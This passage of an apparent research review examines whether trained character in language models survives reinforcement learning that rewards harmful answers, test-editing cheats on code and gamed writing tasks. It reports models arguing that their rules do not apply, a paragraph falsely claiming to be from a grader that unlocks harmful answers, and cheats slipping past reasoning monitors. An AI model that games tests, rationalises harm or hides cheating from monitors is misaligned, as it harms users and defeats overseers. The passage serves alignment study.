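| Character-trained | Constitution | 0–1% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

The character delayed the misbehaviour, and continuing to reward the constitution delayed it further, but the rate was still climbing when the training stopped.

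In one of several controls, Khursheed and colleagues left the rule against harm out of the constitution. The resulting model reached 59% after 60 steps, within the range of the models trained with the rule, so the delay didn't come from the rule itself. Like those models, it had started with almost no harmful answers, so a low starting rate may explain the delay in both cases.

A low starting rate isn't much protection, though. In a separate experiment, the original model learned to answer harmful requests that came with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of its graders. It gave no harmful answers to the test requests at first, but after 150 training steps it answered 96% of those with the paragraph and under 1% of those without it. The reward was a graded score, so training could reinforce even a partly useful answer.

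Another control replaced the harmful maths problems with harmless prompts and kept everything else the same. Harmful answers then rose only to about the original model's rate of 8%, which confirms that the opposing reward caused most of the increase.

The last control matters for personas supplied in a prompt. After 60 steps, the researchers put the constitution back into the prompt of 12 trained models and told them to consider it. Every model gave fewer harmful answers, but most of the effect of the opposing reward remained.

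### Finding reasons why a rule doesn't apply

By the end of this training, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning in which the model argued that its rules did not apply. In one case, the model reasoned that a shiv was only a small weapon. The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as a routine optimisation problem.

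Among harmful answers whose reasoning included a judgment that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer, the character-trained models narrowed the rule to exclude the request in about 72% of cases, compared with 25% for the original model. This suggests that reasoning about rules more often doesn't fully explain the difference.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on user feedback justified whatever training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the situation. The paper called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning".

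The training suggests a simpler explanation for this than a conscience struggling with temptation. The example answers had taught the models to consult their rules, and the later RL scored only the final answer. The models scored low when they consulted a rule and refused, but high when they found an exception to it. The habit of citing rules could therefore survive because it no longer prevented a high score. It had become a surface style in the reasoning instead of the reply. It may still be useful to developers, since a monitor that reads the reasoning could flag a model that keeps finding exceptions to its rules.

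The reason given for the rules made little difference to how often the models gave harmful answers or how they justified them. This seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, where fuller ethical explanations improved behaviour, but that study did not use rewards that opposed the character. The third constitution also gave an unusual reason for avoiding harm, namely that reckless American AI would lose customers to foreign rivals. Character training was run only once for each constitution, so small differences between their effects could have gone unnoticed.

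### Rewarding cheating on code

The second experiment used coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating, for example by editing the tests. To measure cheating, Khursheed and colleagues used new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. On one set, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The version that follows rules because they are assigned reached 52%, and the version based on loyalty to America reached 13%. The difference between these two versions was within the variation between repeated runs, and each average covers only two or three runs.

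For comparison, the researchers trained the same two versions on ordinary bug-fixing tasks for the same number of steps. Their cheating rates were then 0.5% and 6.4%, so coding practice alone doesn't explain the increase.

Adding questions about the constitution, graded by the constitution judge, did not reduce cheating on code, even though these questions made up about a quarter of the training text and some of them concerned the rule against such cheating. The models could apparently learn to endorse the rule in conversation while breaking it in code.

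The rule still had some effect on other tasks. One test used short writing tasks with an exploitable scoring method, such as a thank-you note graded by how many times it used words like "grateful". After the same training in cheating, the character-trained models gamed these tasks about half as often as the original. Because both had the same later training, the difference is an effect of the character. The added constitution questions also helped on these tasks. With them, the two versions gamed 26% and 24% of the tasks, compared with 37% for both when the researchers added ordinary chat requests instead.

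Other traits changed in less predictable ways. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more under pressure, but the character-trained models hardly did. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived both kinds of opposing training. The preference for American companies often declined, even after training on ordinary bug-fixing, which lowered it to 60% in one version and 77% in the other. A trait can therefore fade when nothing in the later training opposes it, so a developer can't assume that the reward caused the decline.

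Character training may also make cheating harder to detect. On software repair tasks, AI monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. The gap disappeared on the 70 tasks where every model cheated, so it came mainly from differences in which tasks the models cheated on. Khursheed and colleagues also describe work by Colognese and Ward (2026), which found that when models with an anti-cheating character learned to cheat anyway, they more often left the cheating out of their reasoning.

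### Studies in which good behaviour lasted

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used RL to train good behaviour directly. They devoted 5% of an OpenAI model's RL data to realistic conversations in which they rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests than one given the same amount of ordinary RL. The gains disappeared when they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, so the improvement depended on the reward and not just the subject matter.

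They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far its scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a model that had not been through RL.

| Test | Model without RL | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health answers) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and conduct | −0.46 | −0.07 |
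| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The training protected health answers only slightly but did much more to keep the bad advice from spreading into other behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* says the comparison model had the same amount of training, but that is true only of other experiments in the paper. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of RL might have made the model's behaviour harder to change. The later training was also supervised fine-tuning on bad answers, which may have different effects from rewarding them.

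Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied training against scheming, which includes secretly breaking rules and deliberately underperforming. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports that the benefit of this training declined only slightly under further RL aimed at capabilities. *Teaching Claude Why* also reported persistence through later training, but in neither case did the later training reward the opposite behaviour. Both results show that a character can withstand more training, which is easier than withstanding training that rewards abandoning it.

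### Studies in which it was lost

In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, the later training was RL on mathematics and code, which did not oppose the character either. Even so, the documents about well-behaved AIs had little effect on realistic tests after RL. On nearly all the chat tests, the models became better behaved as RL went on, whichever documents they had read. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about misaligned AIs did better than the one that had read about aligned AIs. The later training apparently influenced behaviour more than the documents did. But the documents may never have affected behaviour in situations so unlike the ones they described, in which case there was little for RL to remove.

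The ship-dispatching experiment by Baines and colleagues did include opposition, though very little of it. It may seem strange that 164 example decisions could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents, but the other 8,028 examples fitted both the charter and profit, so they gave the model no reason to prefer either motive. Suppose, with a made-up figure, that each of the 164 conflicting examples is only 10% more likely to come from a profit-seeker than from a charter-follower. If they count as independent evidence, together they favour the profit-seeker by

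1.1¹⁶⁴ ≈ 6 million to 1

The effect was weaker in the other direction. When the documents described profit-seeking dispatchers and 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the model chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%.

The conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to how much payoff it gave up by following the charter. As that amount rose, the model followed the charter much less often, whereas it had kept following it when trained without those examples. In the choice model used for payoffs stated in a prompt, this looks like an increase in β, the sensitivity to payoffs, and perhaps a fall in v. A test at a single, small forgone payoff could therefore miss much of the damage.

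Baines and colleagues also replaced the example decisions with RL, using only cases where the charter and profit agreed. With example decisions, a Gemma 4 model that had read about the charter followed it 34 points more often than one that hadn't. With RL and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose profit. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose profit anyway. It may have forgotten some of the rules or ignored them. Most of these conditions had only one training run.

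In the experiment by Jose and Stastny, the documents described cheating as acceptable, so they were consistent with the later reward. About 200 million tokens of these documents did not stop the cheating from turning into general misbehaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without them. Adding a few sentences to the prompt during RL, saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, worked much better and kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

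A second set of documents did shape what the model learned from RL. These documents linked cheating with consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right. After learning to cheat, a model that had read them gave consequentialist reasons much more often, while a model that hadn't barely changed. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override one established in pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one base model, and that link may vary between models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two larger models learned to cheat on code but showed almost no undesired behaviour on tests of character.

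### Why the results differ

| Study | Character training | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *It's Just a Small Weapon* | Documents, examples and RL | RL that rewards breaking a rule | Models break the rule, but some good conduct survives elsewhere |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | RL on beneficial traits | Fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Health answers worsen, other behaviour mostly holds |
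| Schoen and colleagues | Training against scheming | Capabilities RL with no opposing reward | Slight decline |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens of documents | RL on mathematics and code with no opposing reward | Effect remains on similar questions but not in most realistic tests |
| Baines and colleagues | 190 million tokens of documents | 8,192 examples, 164 of them opposing | Charter-following falls from 90% to 13% |
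| Jose and Stastny | 200 million tokens of documents | RL that rewards cheating | Model endorses the documents but misbehaves more widely |

The amount of character training does not predict its effect well. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used the smallest set of documents, along with examples and RL, and the effects persisted after training that directly opposed them. The much larger sets used by OpenAI and by Baines and colleagues did not reliably determine behaviour.

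The stage of training probably matters more. Documents teach a model what a character is like, while examples and RL train it to act that way. *Alignment Pretraining* found a lasting effect from documents after ordinary post-training, but it measured this on written choices similar to those the documents described. Even RL on the constitution didn't protect a rule that later RL rewarded the model for breaking.

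The opposing reward in *It's Just a Small Weapon* was unusually strong. In the first 60 steps, each model made about 15,000 attempts at harmful maths problems and was rewarded every time it complied. In the cheating experiment, every coding task could be exploited. Real training is more likely to reward misbehaviour by accident and only some of the time. That should slow the change, but Baines and colleagues' 164 examples show that even rare opposition can be enough to cause it if nothing else in the data supports the original motive.

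Differences in how closely the test resembles the rewarded task explain much of the remaining disagreement. Jagadeesh and colleagues found little protection for health answers and much more for other behaviour. Character-trained models in *It's Just a Small Weapon* cheated on code but were less likely than the original model to game writing tasks. One study counts as evidence that the character persists and the other mainly as evidence that it is lost, but both found that it weakened most where training rewarded the opposite behaviour.

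### What this means for an invented past

None of these experiments used a life story, so they support only cautious predictions about one. If the refund agent's past is in its weights and the shop rewards approvals, its strictness about refunds will probably disappear. Its wariness about warranties is more likely to survive if the training doesn't include warranty claims. A memory may also be easier to argue away than a rule. The dishonest customer had a sad story and a missing receipt, and almost any new customer will differ in some detail that the agent could cite as a reason to approve.

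Jose and Stastny's second experiment gives some hope for invented pasts, because an invented shopkeeper is mostly a new association. But the invented past is supposed to make an obliging assistant say no, which works against one of the assistant's most established habits.

Later training changes the model but not the backstory in its prompt or the memories in its store. If the backstory is present while the shop rewards approvals, the agent can learn that the story makes no difference to the right answer. If the developer adds the backstory afterwards, it has to counteract what the model has already learned, and restoring the constitution to the prompt in *It's Just a Small Weapon* did this only partly. The agent might still retrieve the memory of the dishonest customer and mention it in every reply, even if it no longer affects its decisions. Developers who move an agent to a newly trained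 model therefore need to measure D(c) again, even if its backstory and memories are unchanged.
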